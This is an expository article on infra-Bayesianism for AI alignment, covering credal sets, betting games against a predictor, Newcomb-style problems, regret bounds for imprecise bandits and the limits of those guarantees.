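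The theorem requires a normalized predictor. Some programs in the Solomonoff prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit sum to less than one. Normalizing rescales them at each step to sum to one. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every bit is written twice. At infinitely many of the repeats, the unnormalized predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to well below one, so its probability for the correct repeat does not converge to one.

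The objection shows that a predictor can learn a partial rule without credal sets. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether their result extends to rules that involve chance, and how fast the predictor learns. Kusum answers both questions for the reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff induction. Suppose an incomplete model gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history. If the true distribution stays within these bounds, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted interval with probability one. If the bounds take 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is below 3,500 over the whole infinite sequence. The proof again compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the predictor's own forecasts, this time moving any that fall outside the interval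 to the nearest endpoint.

An agent with limited computing power cannot use that argument, because its class does not contain its own forecasts. A Bayesian with a small class can fail to learn even the simplest partial rule. Suppose the even bits are always zero, and 99 percent of the odd bits are ones, with the exceptions following no pattern. The agent has two hypotheses:

- Sharp: even bits are always zero, and odd bits are fair coin tosses.
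- Vague: even bits are zero with probability 0.6, and odd bits are one with probability 0.99.

Sharp's average log loss is 0.69 per pair of bits, all of it on the odd bit. Vague's is 0.57, with 0.51 on the even bit and 0.06 on the odd bit, so the posterior concentrates on Vague. After a million even bits, all zero, the agent still assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the next even bit being zero.

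A hypothesis that combined the better half of each would solve this case, but an agent cannot list every possible pattern for the odd bits. Kosoy's forecaster avoids the problem because its family includes the hypothesis "the even bits are zero", which is not penalized for making no prediction about the odd bits. However, Kosoy's theorem proves only that suitable prices exist and gives no efficient way to find them.

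### A questioner who knows the answers

Definite forecasts about the unpredictable part of the world can also lead to bad decisions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows this with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. Assume the two answers are independent. Omega, the predictor from the previous section, chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins 1.1 points, a wrong one loses 1, and refusing scores 0.

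Bob is a Bayesian who believes that his bets have no influence on the true answers. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 points from a bet, so he bets. But Omega knows both answers and knows how Bob would bet, so it asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which has a probability of 1/4. His expected result is

$$0.25\times 1.1-0.75\times 1=-0.475.$$

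A more suspicious prior does not help Bob. If he suspects that Omega likes to ask questions whose answer is no, he bets on no, and Omega looks for a question whose answer is yes. Whatever his distribution, he assigns either yes or no a probability of at least one half once he hears the question, so one of the two bets has an expected gain of at least 0.05 points. Bob therefore always finds a bet worth taking, as long as his model makes Omega's choice independent of how he bets.

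Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the answers are two fair coin tosses and Omega's choice depends on them in any way at all. If she plans to bet on yes for both questions, one member of the set gives these results:

| True answers | Probability | Question Omega asks | Ingrid's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1/4 | either | +1.1 |
| yes, no | 1/4 | the one whose answer is no | −1 |
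| no, yes | 1/4 | the one whose answer is no | −1 |
| no, no | 1/4 | either | −1 |

The expected value is again −0.475. Every other pair of bets has a similar worst case. Betting on only one question is slightly worse: its lower expectation is −0.5, because Omega can ask the other question whenever the bet would have won. Refusing always gives 0, so Ingrid refuses.

Gelb calls the game a Dutch book, meaning a series of bets that guarantees a loss, but Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and loses only on average. The example also assumes that the player has no private source of randomness. If Bob could toss a coin that Omega cannot foresee, and did so after hearing the question, he would be right half the time whatever Omega asked. The lower expectation of that policy is 0.05, so Ingrid would bet as well.

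Bob's mistake is partly one of decision theory. If he had an accurate model of Omega, he could work out in advance that any plan to bet leads to a loss. He would then refuse to bet if he followed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance, taking into account how others respond to it. A reader of the forum post *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asks why not simply combine Bayesian beliefs with UDT. According to the reply, the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism is realizability. Bob would need an exact hypothesis about an agent more powerful than himself, whereas Ingrid only has to leave Omega's choice open.

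### Keeping to a plan

Ingrid makes only one decision, but an agent that acts over time also has to revise its credal sets as observations come in. In 2020, Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, set out to summarize Kosoy's posts on incomplete models and found that the mathematics did not quite work. Appel and Kosoy could not find a good way to update a set of environments, so they developed a more general kind of hypothesis. They presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

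The obvious method is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes statisticians doing this when they cannot settle on a single prior. But an agent that combines this method with the maxmin rule can abandon its own plans.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with two environments called COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then calls heads or tails. With their original payoffs, the agent becomes indifferent between two calls that it had ranked differently in advance. Changing two of the payoffs slightly, from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.9, makes it reverse its plan outright:

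| Coin | Call | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| heads | tails | 0 | 0.9 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, assigns no probabilities to the environments, and cannot randomize. Before the toss, it compares policies. Always calling tails has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.7 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Calling whatever the coin shows earns 1 in COPY but only 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.3. The other two policies guarantee no more than 0.3, so the best plan is to call tails every time.

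If the coin lands heads, updating each environment separately leaves both in the set, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Calling heads now guarantees 0.1, the reward in REVERSE HEADS, while calling tails guarantees 0, the reward in COPY, so the agent abandons its plan and calls heads. If it always reasons this way, it calls whatever the coin shows, and before the toss that policy guarantees only 0.3.

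The agent has forgotten that it would have done well in COPY if the coin had landed tails. That makes COPY less of a threat, and REVERSE HEADS is the environment it needs to guard against. To keep this information, Appel and Kosoy attach two numbers to each distribution. The first is a scale λ, which records how probable the distribution made the observations so far. The second is an offset *b*, which records the expected reward from branches that the observations have ruled out. The value of a reward function *f* is then λ𝔼_μ[*f*] + *b*. In the notation that Aryal and colleagues use, an observation changes these quantities as follows:

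$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

*L* is 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others, and *g* is the reward the agent's plan would have earned. After the coin lands heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5. COPY has an offset of 0.5, because calling tails on tails earns 1 point half the time. REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0.25. The agent now compares its two calls again:

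- Heads is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.3.
- Tails is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.7 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5.

These are the numbers the agent calculated before the toss, and it calls tails as planned. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency. An agent that lacks it has reason to restrict its own future choices.

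The agent then rescales all the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This does not change the ranking. In the example, both scales become 1, the offset of COPY stays at 0.5, and the offset of REVERSE HEADS becomes 0.

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of these extended distributions that meets some further technical conditions. Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition that does not mention distributions. A probability distribution can be seen as a linear rule that assigns an expected value to every reward function. An infradistribution is a rule that only has to be monotone and concave. Monotone means that increasing a reward function everywhere never lowers its value. Concave means that the average of two reward functions is worth at least the average of their values. In the first urn example, the bets on red and black are worth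 0.3 and 0.55, an average of 0.425, while holding half of each pays 0.5 whatever happens.

If every set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. In general, though, an infra-Bayesian must also know the reward function and what it would have done in the branches that did not happen, neither of which a Bayesian needs to update on an observation.

### Hypotheses about an environment that predicts the agent

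In Newcomb's problem, one box always holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds $1 million if Omega has predicted that the player will take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The player can take the closed box alone or take both.

The hypotheses in the opening section describe how an environment responds to actions, but Omega responds to the player's policy before the player acts. A simple credal set with two environments, one in which the closed box is full and one in which it is empty, leads to the wrong choice. The maxmin rule selects both boxes because together they guarantee $1,000, whereas the closed box alone may be empty, but a player who takes both never gets the million.

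Appel and Kosoy solve this with what they call the Nirvana trick. Each environment in the set includes a fixed prediction of the player's policy. If the player ever acts against the prediction, the player receives an infinite reward. This is consistent with anything the player will observe, because Omega is never wrong. The rewards are now as follows:

| Player takes | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Worst case |
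|---|---|---|---|
| closed box only | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The maxmin rule now selects taking only the closed box. The worst case is always an environment whose prediction is correct, so a set of ordinary environments works as a hypothesis about an environment that responds to the player's policy. Appel and Kosoy generalize this by defining a hypothesis as a function that takes a policy and returns a set of possible results.

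Infinite rewards look like an arbitrary device. A later post in Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, replaces them with contradictions. In its hypotheses, the total probability can be less than one, and the missing part is the probability that something logically impossible has happened. The post measures losses instead of rewards. An impossible branch adds nothing to the expected loss, so it can never make a case the worst one. A player that faces the problem repeatedly with this hypothesis in its prior must come to take only the closed box to have low regret.

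Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the rest of the world, also recommends taking only the closed box. It differs from infra-Bayesianism in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays the player $1 million only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so evidential decision theory recommends refusing. An infra-Bayesian pays because its update keeps a record of what the same policy earns on tails.

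The Nirvana trick works only if the prediction can be tested. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that the player, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. Even for a player who would leave it behind, the credal set includes an environment in which Omega wrongly predicts otherwise and leaves the second box empty. The player then never sees that box full, so nothing contradicts the prediction and the player never receives the infinite reward.

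Appel and Kosoy call the condition for success pseudocausality, which requires that nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. If the box is sometimes full by accident, however rarely, every prediction has some chance of being tested and the method works again. An agent can get a similar effect by occasionally acting at random. Kosoy told AXRP that this solution felt "a little hacky", though learning agents often need some randomness anyway to explore.

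### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that considered every conceivable environment possible could not use the maxmin rule to choose a policy. For every policy, some environment would give it nothing, so every policy would have a lower expectation of zero. Even a small credal set can cause this problem. Suppose a farmer can either water the crop or rest, and a frost may kill the crop whatever the farmer does. Watering is worth 0.9 and resting 0.2 if there is no frost, and both are worth 0 if there is. If the farmer puts both kinds of weather in one credal set, both choices have a lower expectation of 0 and the rule is indifferent between them.

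Infra-Bayesians can answer that the worst case applies only within a hypothesis. If the farmer treats frost and fair weather as separate hypotheses, and gives frost a weight of 0.9, watering is worth 0.09 and resting 0.02. Frost adds the same amount to both values, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ingrid could moderate her caution in the same way by also considering a hypothesis in which the questioner chooses at random. She would start betting once that hypothesis had a weight above about 90 percent, where a likely gain of 0.05 points begins to outweigh an unlikely loss of 0.475.

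Under this answer, the agent's choice depends heavily on which possibilities are put in the same set. Suppose resting in a frost is worth 0.01 because it saves water. If both kinds of weather are in one set, the rule now selects resting, and the farmer gives up 0.7 in fair weather to gain 0.01 in a frost. With separate hypotheses and the same weights as before, watering still scores higher, at 0.09 to 0.029. The theory does not specify which uncertainties should get weights and which belong inside a set. An agent that can give sensible weights to two possibilities should do so, and keep credal sets for what it cannot describe well enough to weigh.

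Appel and Kosoy also point out that the lower expectation is a guarantee rather than a forecast. If nothing in the world is working against the agent, it will do better than the guarantee, but it may still do worse than a less cautious agent. In one of Aryal and colleagues' simulations, where traps were possible but rare, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was about 40 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with an accurate prior. The same caution helps against a real opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the maxmin rule gives the best result that any policy can guarantee.

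Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much the theory can guarantee in return. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", but suggests that the theory may be bringing the problem closer to a solution.

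## What infra-Bayesian learning guarantees, and where the guarantees stop

Regret usually compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent may never identify the true environment. At best it finds a credal set that contains that environment, so its regret needs a benchmark that depends only on the credal set. The natural choice is the value that the maxmin rule guarantees.

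Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define this regret for an agent that acts in rounds. A hypothesis *M* gives each action *a* a credal set *M*(*a*) of distributions over what the agent may observe. An environment θ is consistent with *M*, written θ ⊨ *M*, if in every round and after every history its distribution belongs to the set for the chosen action. Let *f*(*a*) be the lowest expected reward that *M*(*a*) allows. The regret of a policy π over *T* rounds is then

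$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Bigl(T\cdot\max_a f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}[r_1+\dots+r_T]\Bigr).$$

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Suppose *M* allows arm 1 to yield a point with any probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and arm 2 with any probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The guaranteed values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the benchmark is 0.4 points a round. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have yielded 0.7. An agent that always pulls arm 1 has a regret of 0.1 a round, because arm 1 may yield only 0.3.

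This definition makes sense even if no distribution in the prior is true. A regret bound still holds if the payoffs drift, depend on the agent's past choices or follow no computable rule, as long as they stay within the set. Several hypotheses can also be true at once. If the class contains another true hypothesis, under which arm 1 pays at least 0.6, an agent with low regret for every hypothesis must eventually earn about 0.6. Appel and Kosoy point out that such an agent does at least about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees.

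A more demanding benchmark would be the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it because, for some problems with many steps per episode, regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Bandits with credal sets

Standard bandit theory assumes either that each arm has a fixed reward distribution or that rewards vary arbitrarily over time but depend on the arm in some regular way. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) instead gives each arm a fixed credal set and lets the reward distribution vary within it.

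In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach on one road and to the cinema on another, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The city has to learn the two averages and makes no assumption about the split. A small change in timing might send many drivers to the other road, so neither standard theory applies.

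Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis:

1. Among the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward.
2. Pull its best arm until the average outcome can rule out a large part of the remaining hypotheses.
3. Discard those hypotheses and start again.

If the arm pays what the hypothesis guarantees, the agent loses nothing, because no remaining hypothesis guarantees more. If it pays less, the average outcome contradicts the hypothesis and the agent discards it. Kosoy proves that over *N* rounds the expected regret is at most

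$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N\right),$$

plus a term that does not grow with √*N*. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. *D*_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, *D*_W is the number of equations that define each credal set, and *R* and *S* describe the geometry of the problem. A hundred times as many rounds reduces the bound on regret per round to about a tenth. If hypotheses that lead to wrong choices always differ from the truth by some fixed margin in the average outcomes they allow, the regret grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

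The theorem covers equations, such as "beach and cinema trips average 1,000 a day in total", but not inequalities, such as "at least 1,000 a day". Kosoy shows that this restriction matters with a family of inequality hypotheses in *D* dimensions for which regret grows at least as fast as *N*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)). With 21 dimensions, the exponent is 0.9. Leaving out constants, that is about 250,000 points of regret over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a bound that grows as √*N*. Many useful partial rules are inequalities, including the earlier example of a sensor whose readings each have a probability of at least 0.1.

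### A general bound

Appel and Kosoy prove a bound that does not require equations. Their agent keeps an estimate of the environment and chooses actions that either earn nearly the guaranteed reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. Its regret is at most

$$2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here β limits the total distance by which the estimates fall outside the true credal set, α limits how much they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec, measures how much reward per round the agent may still lose under hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its estimate. As *T* grows, ε shrinks, and fewer hypotheses remain hard to distinguish from the estimate.

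Ordinary learning theory does not need a separate α, because an accurate estimate cannot overstate the reward for long, but with credal sets it can. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis in every round but is always too high. Appel and Kosoy's estimator is a prediction market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, with an extra bettor who profits whenever the market overstates the reward. For a finite class of hypotheses, β is at most ln(2|*H*|/δ). With δ at 1 percent, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million, so large classes add little to the estimation error.

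The coefficient also determines which classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some exponent below one. A class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

Appel and Kosoy apply the bound to agents that act over several steps. In a robust Markov decision process, each action leads to a next state whose distribution may be anything in a credal set. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps, they obtain a regret of

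$$\tilde O\bigl(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\bigr),$$

whereas the best earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3). The improvement is real, but the numbers are still large. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below 0.1 points an episode only after 40 million episodes.

The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match its dependence on *T*. Kosoy's thesis on bandits also does not address computational complexity. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that lack the resources to compute exact hypotheses, but these theorems establish only how much experience an agent needs.

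### Predicting sets of outcomes

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, drops probabilities and rewards and counts mistakes. A hypothesis *h* gives each situation *x* a set of outcomes that may occur. The learner predicts a set α and then sees the outcome *y*. With *h*\* as the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct if

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

For example, a learner might predict a set of possible next characters in a file written in an unknown programming language. The set must include the character that appears. It must also exclude every character that the syntax forbids, so the learner can't succeed by always predicting every character.

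In the ordinary theory, where each situation has one correct outcome, the best achievable number of mistakes over *N* rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to *N*. Kosoy proves that in ambiguous learning, it is constant, proportional to √*N*, or proportional to *N*, up to logarithmic factors.

One of Kosoy's examples falls in the √*N* case. Every whole number can have the label 0 or 1, except for one secret number whose label is always 1. A learner with 10,000 rounds can predict "0 or 1" for each number until that number has appeared 100 times with only the label 1, then predict "1" for as long as its label stays 1. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the secret number by predicting too wide a set. At most 100 numbers can appear 100 times, and each can cause at most one mistake by turning out to have the label 0, so the learner makes at most 200 mistakes in total.

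Learning is slower here because the learner does not find out when its prediction was too wide. A label of 1 is compatible with the prediction "0 or 1", whether or not 0 was possible. With a thousand ordinary hypotheses, a learner can limit itself to at most nine mistakes by predicting so that each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. But if the secret number has a thousand possible values, even the best learner can be forced to make 999 mistakes over a million rounds.

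### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with classical ones. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary prior on four two-armed bandit problems, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

Aryal and colleagues then used the bandit from the start of this section, with payoff ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. Compared with the best arm in the true environment, it loses at most 0.3 points a round, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5. But the comparison is biased toward the infra-Bayesian agent, because each classical agent was certain of one extreme combination of payoffs. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2.

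In one version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the closed box holds either $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, taking only the closed box earns an average of 10*q* dollars, and taking both earns 11 − 10*q*. The agent correctly takes one box when *q* is above 0.55 and both when it is below. The programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

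In the most informative experiment, the agent must learn which of two arms yields a point 70 percent of the time and which does so 30 percent of the time. In a risky world, the 70 percent arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The published results are consistent with a 1 percent chance per pull and runs of 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent puts safe and risky worlds in one credal set, while each Bayesian agent assigns a definite probability to the world being risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the results were as follows:

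| Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |

The Bayesian does this badly only if it greatly underestimates the probability that the world is risky. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, it values that arm at about 0.7 − 10*p* points a pull, where *p* is the probability it assigns to a risky world. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the Bayesian avoids the dangerous arm whenever *p* is above about 4 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent is also cautious where caution is unnecessary, as its high regret in mostly safe worlds showed.

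Aryal and colleagues specified the payoff ranges, the two kinds of world and the grouping into credal sets by hand. Their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which actions do not change the state of the world. They note that its regret still grows linearly with time. In the first bandit, it does so because they measure regret against the best arm in the true environment. Under the infra-Bayesian definition, always pulling arm 2 has zero regret.

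### Traps

The agent in that experiment can change arms after the large loss, so the loss is not strictly a trap. Kosoy's earlier example is a trap because the misery or bliss is permanent. In a two-door version, misery is behind door A in the first environment and door B in the second.

Suppose bliss is worth 1 point a round and misery 0, and an agent opens door A with probability *p*. Over *n* rounds its expected regret is *pn* in the first environment and (1 − *p*)*n* in the second. These sum to *n*, so at least one is *n*/2 or more. The agent learns which environment it is in as soon as it goes through a door, but by then it is too late to use the knowledge. No learning algorithm can therefore make regret per round shrink to zero in both environments.

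Credal sets do not solve this problem. A single environment is a credal set with one member, so the same calculation applies to infra-Bayesian regret. If the agent puts both environments in one credal set, the best value it can guarantee is *n*/2, by tossing a coin to choose the door. Its regret is then zero, but only because regret is measured against this lower value, and the agent still ends up in permanent misery half the time.

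The positive theorems all either exclude traps or account for the resulting losses in the benchmark. In Kosoy's bandits, an early mistake may reduce rewards forever, but only in ways the credal set allows, and the guaranteed value already accounts for these. Appel and Kosoy's multi-step agents start each episode from the same state, so a mistake can lose at most one episode's reward. Kosoy also proved that a class of hypotheses with finitely many hidden states is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does. An agent that hands control to a successor may not meet this condition, because it may be unable to take control back.

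### Low regret and foolish behavior

Even without traps, low regret does not guarantee sensible behavior, as David Matolcsi argues in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. In one of his examples, an agent sees a 0 or a 1 each round and loses 10 points for each 1. It cannot influence which it sees. It also chooses between action X, which loses it nothing, and action Y, which loses it 1 point, so it should always choose X.

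Suppose each of the agent's hypotheses gives a range for the probability of a 1, which is the same for both actions. Now consider a foolish policy: choose Y for as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switch to X permanently when the pattern breaks. If the observations really do alternate, this policy wastes a point every round forever. Yet it has low regret under every hypothesis:

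- If the probability of a 1 can be at most 0.99, the pattern survives each pair of rounds with a probability of at most 0.99. The agent wastes at most about 200 points on average, which is negligible over a long life.
- If the probability can be higher than 0.99, the worst case is a 1 in almost every round, which costs at least 9.9 points a round. The alternating pattern costs only 6, including the wasted point, so it is not the worst case and does not add to the regret.

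The example fails if the class also contains a hypothesis under which a 1 has a probability of at most 0.1 after X, but anything can happen after Y. Choosing X then guarantees an average loss of at most 1 point a round, while the foolish policy can lose 6. Its regret is 5 points a round, so a low-regret agent could not use it.

Matolcsi also shows how a partial rule can exclude a foolish policy. Suppose the observation is 1 in rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and 0 otherwise. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly, but a simple one requires a 0 in every round whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open. Under that hypothesis, an agent that always chooses X loses at most 6.67 points a round. An agent that responds to the square-free pattern by choosing Y loses 7.08, so its regret is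 about 0.4 a round. A low-regret agent therefore cannot behave that way, even though it has no exact hypothesis about the sequence.

This works because the partial rule accounts for most of the zeros. The zeros it doesn't predict save the agent about 0.6 points a round, less than the 1 point it would lose by choosing Y. The protection disappears when the agent gains more from unexplained good luck than it loses from a mistake. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The rain then stops and the agent finds a coin, and its hypotheses explain neither event. The agent is now doing better than its benchmark, so it could touch the stove again without incurring regret.

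One suggested remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi objects that such an average needs a time frame. If the frame is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the limit. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may be unable to test the hypothesis in time. For example, to check whether a stove starts producing gold after half a lifetime of burns, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned.

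A commenter on the post replies that the agent would touch the stove to explore, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answers that the agent has already explored the stove, and that a change in the weather should not undo what it learned. The commenter concedes that an agent with low regret could still touch the stove, but expects a natural algorithm to do so only if some plausible hypothesis favors it. The commenter also proposes that the agent's behavior should approach a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. This proposal fails because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy. Matolcsi's objection to the regret bounds stands, though it does not show that any particular algorithm would behave so badly.

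### Realizability one level up

All of these guarantees assume that some credal set in the hypothesis class contains the true environment. This is still a realizability assumption, though Appel and Kosoy call it "much weaker and more realistic" than the usual one. *Ambiguous Online Learning* does not cover the case where no hypothesis is true, and Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods do not work there.

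An agent can always satisfy the assumption by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but low regret under that hypothesis guarantees nothing useful. The regret bound is useful only if the class contains a true hypothesis that also guarantees a good reward.

A nearly correct rule can still fail. Suppose one in a thousand even bits is one and the rest are zero. The hypothesis "every even bit is zero" is then false, and the learners in *Ambiguous Online Learning* permanently discard a hypothesis after one contradiction. If the exceptions are random, the agent can use a wider credal set in which each even bit is zero with probability at least 0.999. This lowers the guaranteed reward for guessing even bits from 1 to 0.999 per guess. But if the exceptions follow a fixed pattern that the agent has not found, the wider set is also false, because each exception is certain to be a one.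 The agent then needs a hypothesis about how often exceptions occur over a period of time, which raises Matolcsi's problem of choosing a time frame.

In bandit problems, widening a hypothesis gives a guarantee close to the one that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each arm has a fixed distribution, and an ordinary hypothesis ν is wrong about the probability of any event by at most *d*. A credal set that contains every distribution within *d* of ν then contains the true one. The reward it guarantees is at most *d* below what the best arm would earn under ν, which is itself at most *d* below what the truly best arm earns in reality. An agent with low regret for the widened hypothesis therefore falls short of the truly best arm by at most about 2*d* a round. If *d* is 0.01, that is 2 percent of the maximum reward. The agent does not need to know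 *d*, because it can include several widths in its hypothesis class.

Credal sets can also be wide in some situations and narrow in others. Appel and Kosoy object that the usual guarantees for approximate hypotheses require the approximation to be good in every state, while real approximations are often good only in particular regions. A self-driving car could have precise hypotheses about how cars move and very loose ones about what other drivers will decide.

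The assumption is therefore weaker than the old one. But a limited agent still needs a hypothesis class that is small enough to use and rich enough to contain a true hypothesis with a useful guarantee. Matolcsi doubts that theory can show that such a class is realistic. The commenter thinks it is natural to assume that one exists, partly because simple deep-learning algorithms work well across many different domains. That success is evidence that some simple methods learn a great deal about the world, but nobody has derived a regret bound of this kind from it.

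## Reasoning about a successor with limited computing power

An agent can sometimes approve a successor using ordinary probability theory alone. Suppose a prize worth 100 points is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The agent can open a box now or leave the choice to its later self, which will see where the prize is before choosing. Opening a box now earns 50 points on average, and waiting earns 100. The agent is certain its later self will get the prize, even though it cannot predict which box that self will open.

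The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. Let *u*(*a*) be the reward for action *a*, and let *e* stand for what the agent may observe before it acts. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

The left side is the value of observing first, and the right side is the value of acting now. The action that looks best now is still available after any observation, so the agent switches only if another action then looks better. Averaging over the possible observations gives the inequality. In the two-box case, waiting is worth 80 points if the clue names the right box 80 percent of the time and 50 points if the clue is uninformative.

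Good's theorem assumes that the later self has the same goals, updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. Looking must also take no time or resources and leave the boxes unchanged. Under these conditions, the later self differs from the agent only in what it has seen.

### Trusting someone else's probabilities

The agent waits because it trusts what its later self will believe. Philosophers describe this trust with the reflection principle, which Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1980s. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, uses a version about averages. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the probabilities the agent may later have, and *A*ᵢ is the statement that it will have *P*ᵢ, then for any statement *A*

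$$P(A)=\sum_i P_i(A)\,P(A_i).$$

In the two-box case, the agent now gives the left box a probability of one half. Its later self is equally likely to give it a probability of 1 or 0, so the average is still one half. An agent that expected its confidence to rise on average should already have raised it.

As Huttegger notes, philosophers widely agree that the principle fails when beliefs change through forgetting, manipulation or misinformation. Even if the average is right, the later self may make bad decisions. Suppose a drug will make the later self certain that the prize is in whichever box is empty. The average is still one half, but the later self always opens the empty box. Van Fraassen's own version rules this out by requiring that an agent who learned only that its later self will give *A* the probability *x* would also give *A* the probability *x*.

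An agent can have good reason to hand over a decision even when reflection fails. Suppose an adviser says "80 percent left" or "80 percent right", each half the time, and the box it names holds the prize 90 percent of the time. The agent would not adopt the adviser's 80 percent, so reflection fails, but it should still let the adviser choose its bets. The adviser will refuse some good bets, such as one that gains 1 point if the prize is in the named box and loses 5 if it isn't. However, the agent would also refuse that bet if it had to choose without the adviser.

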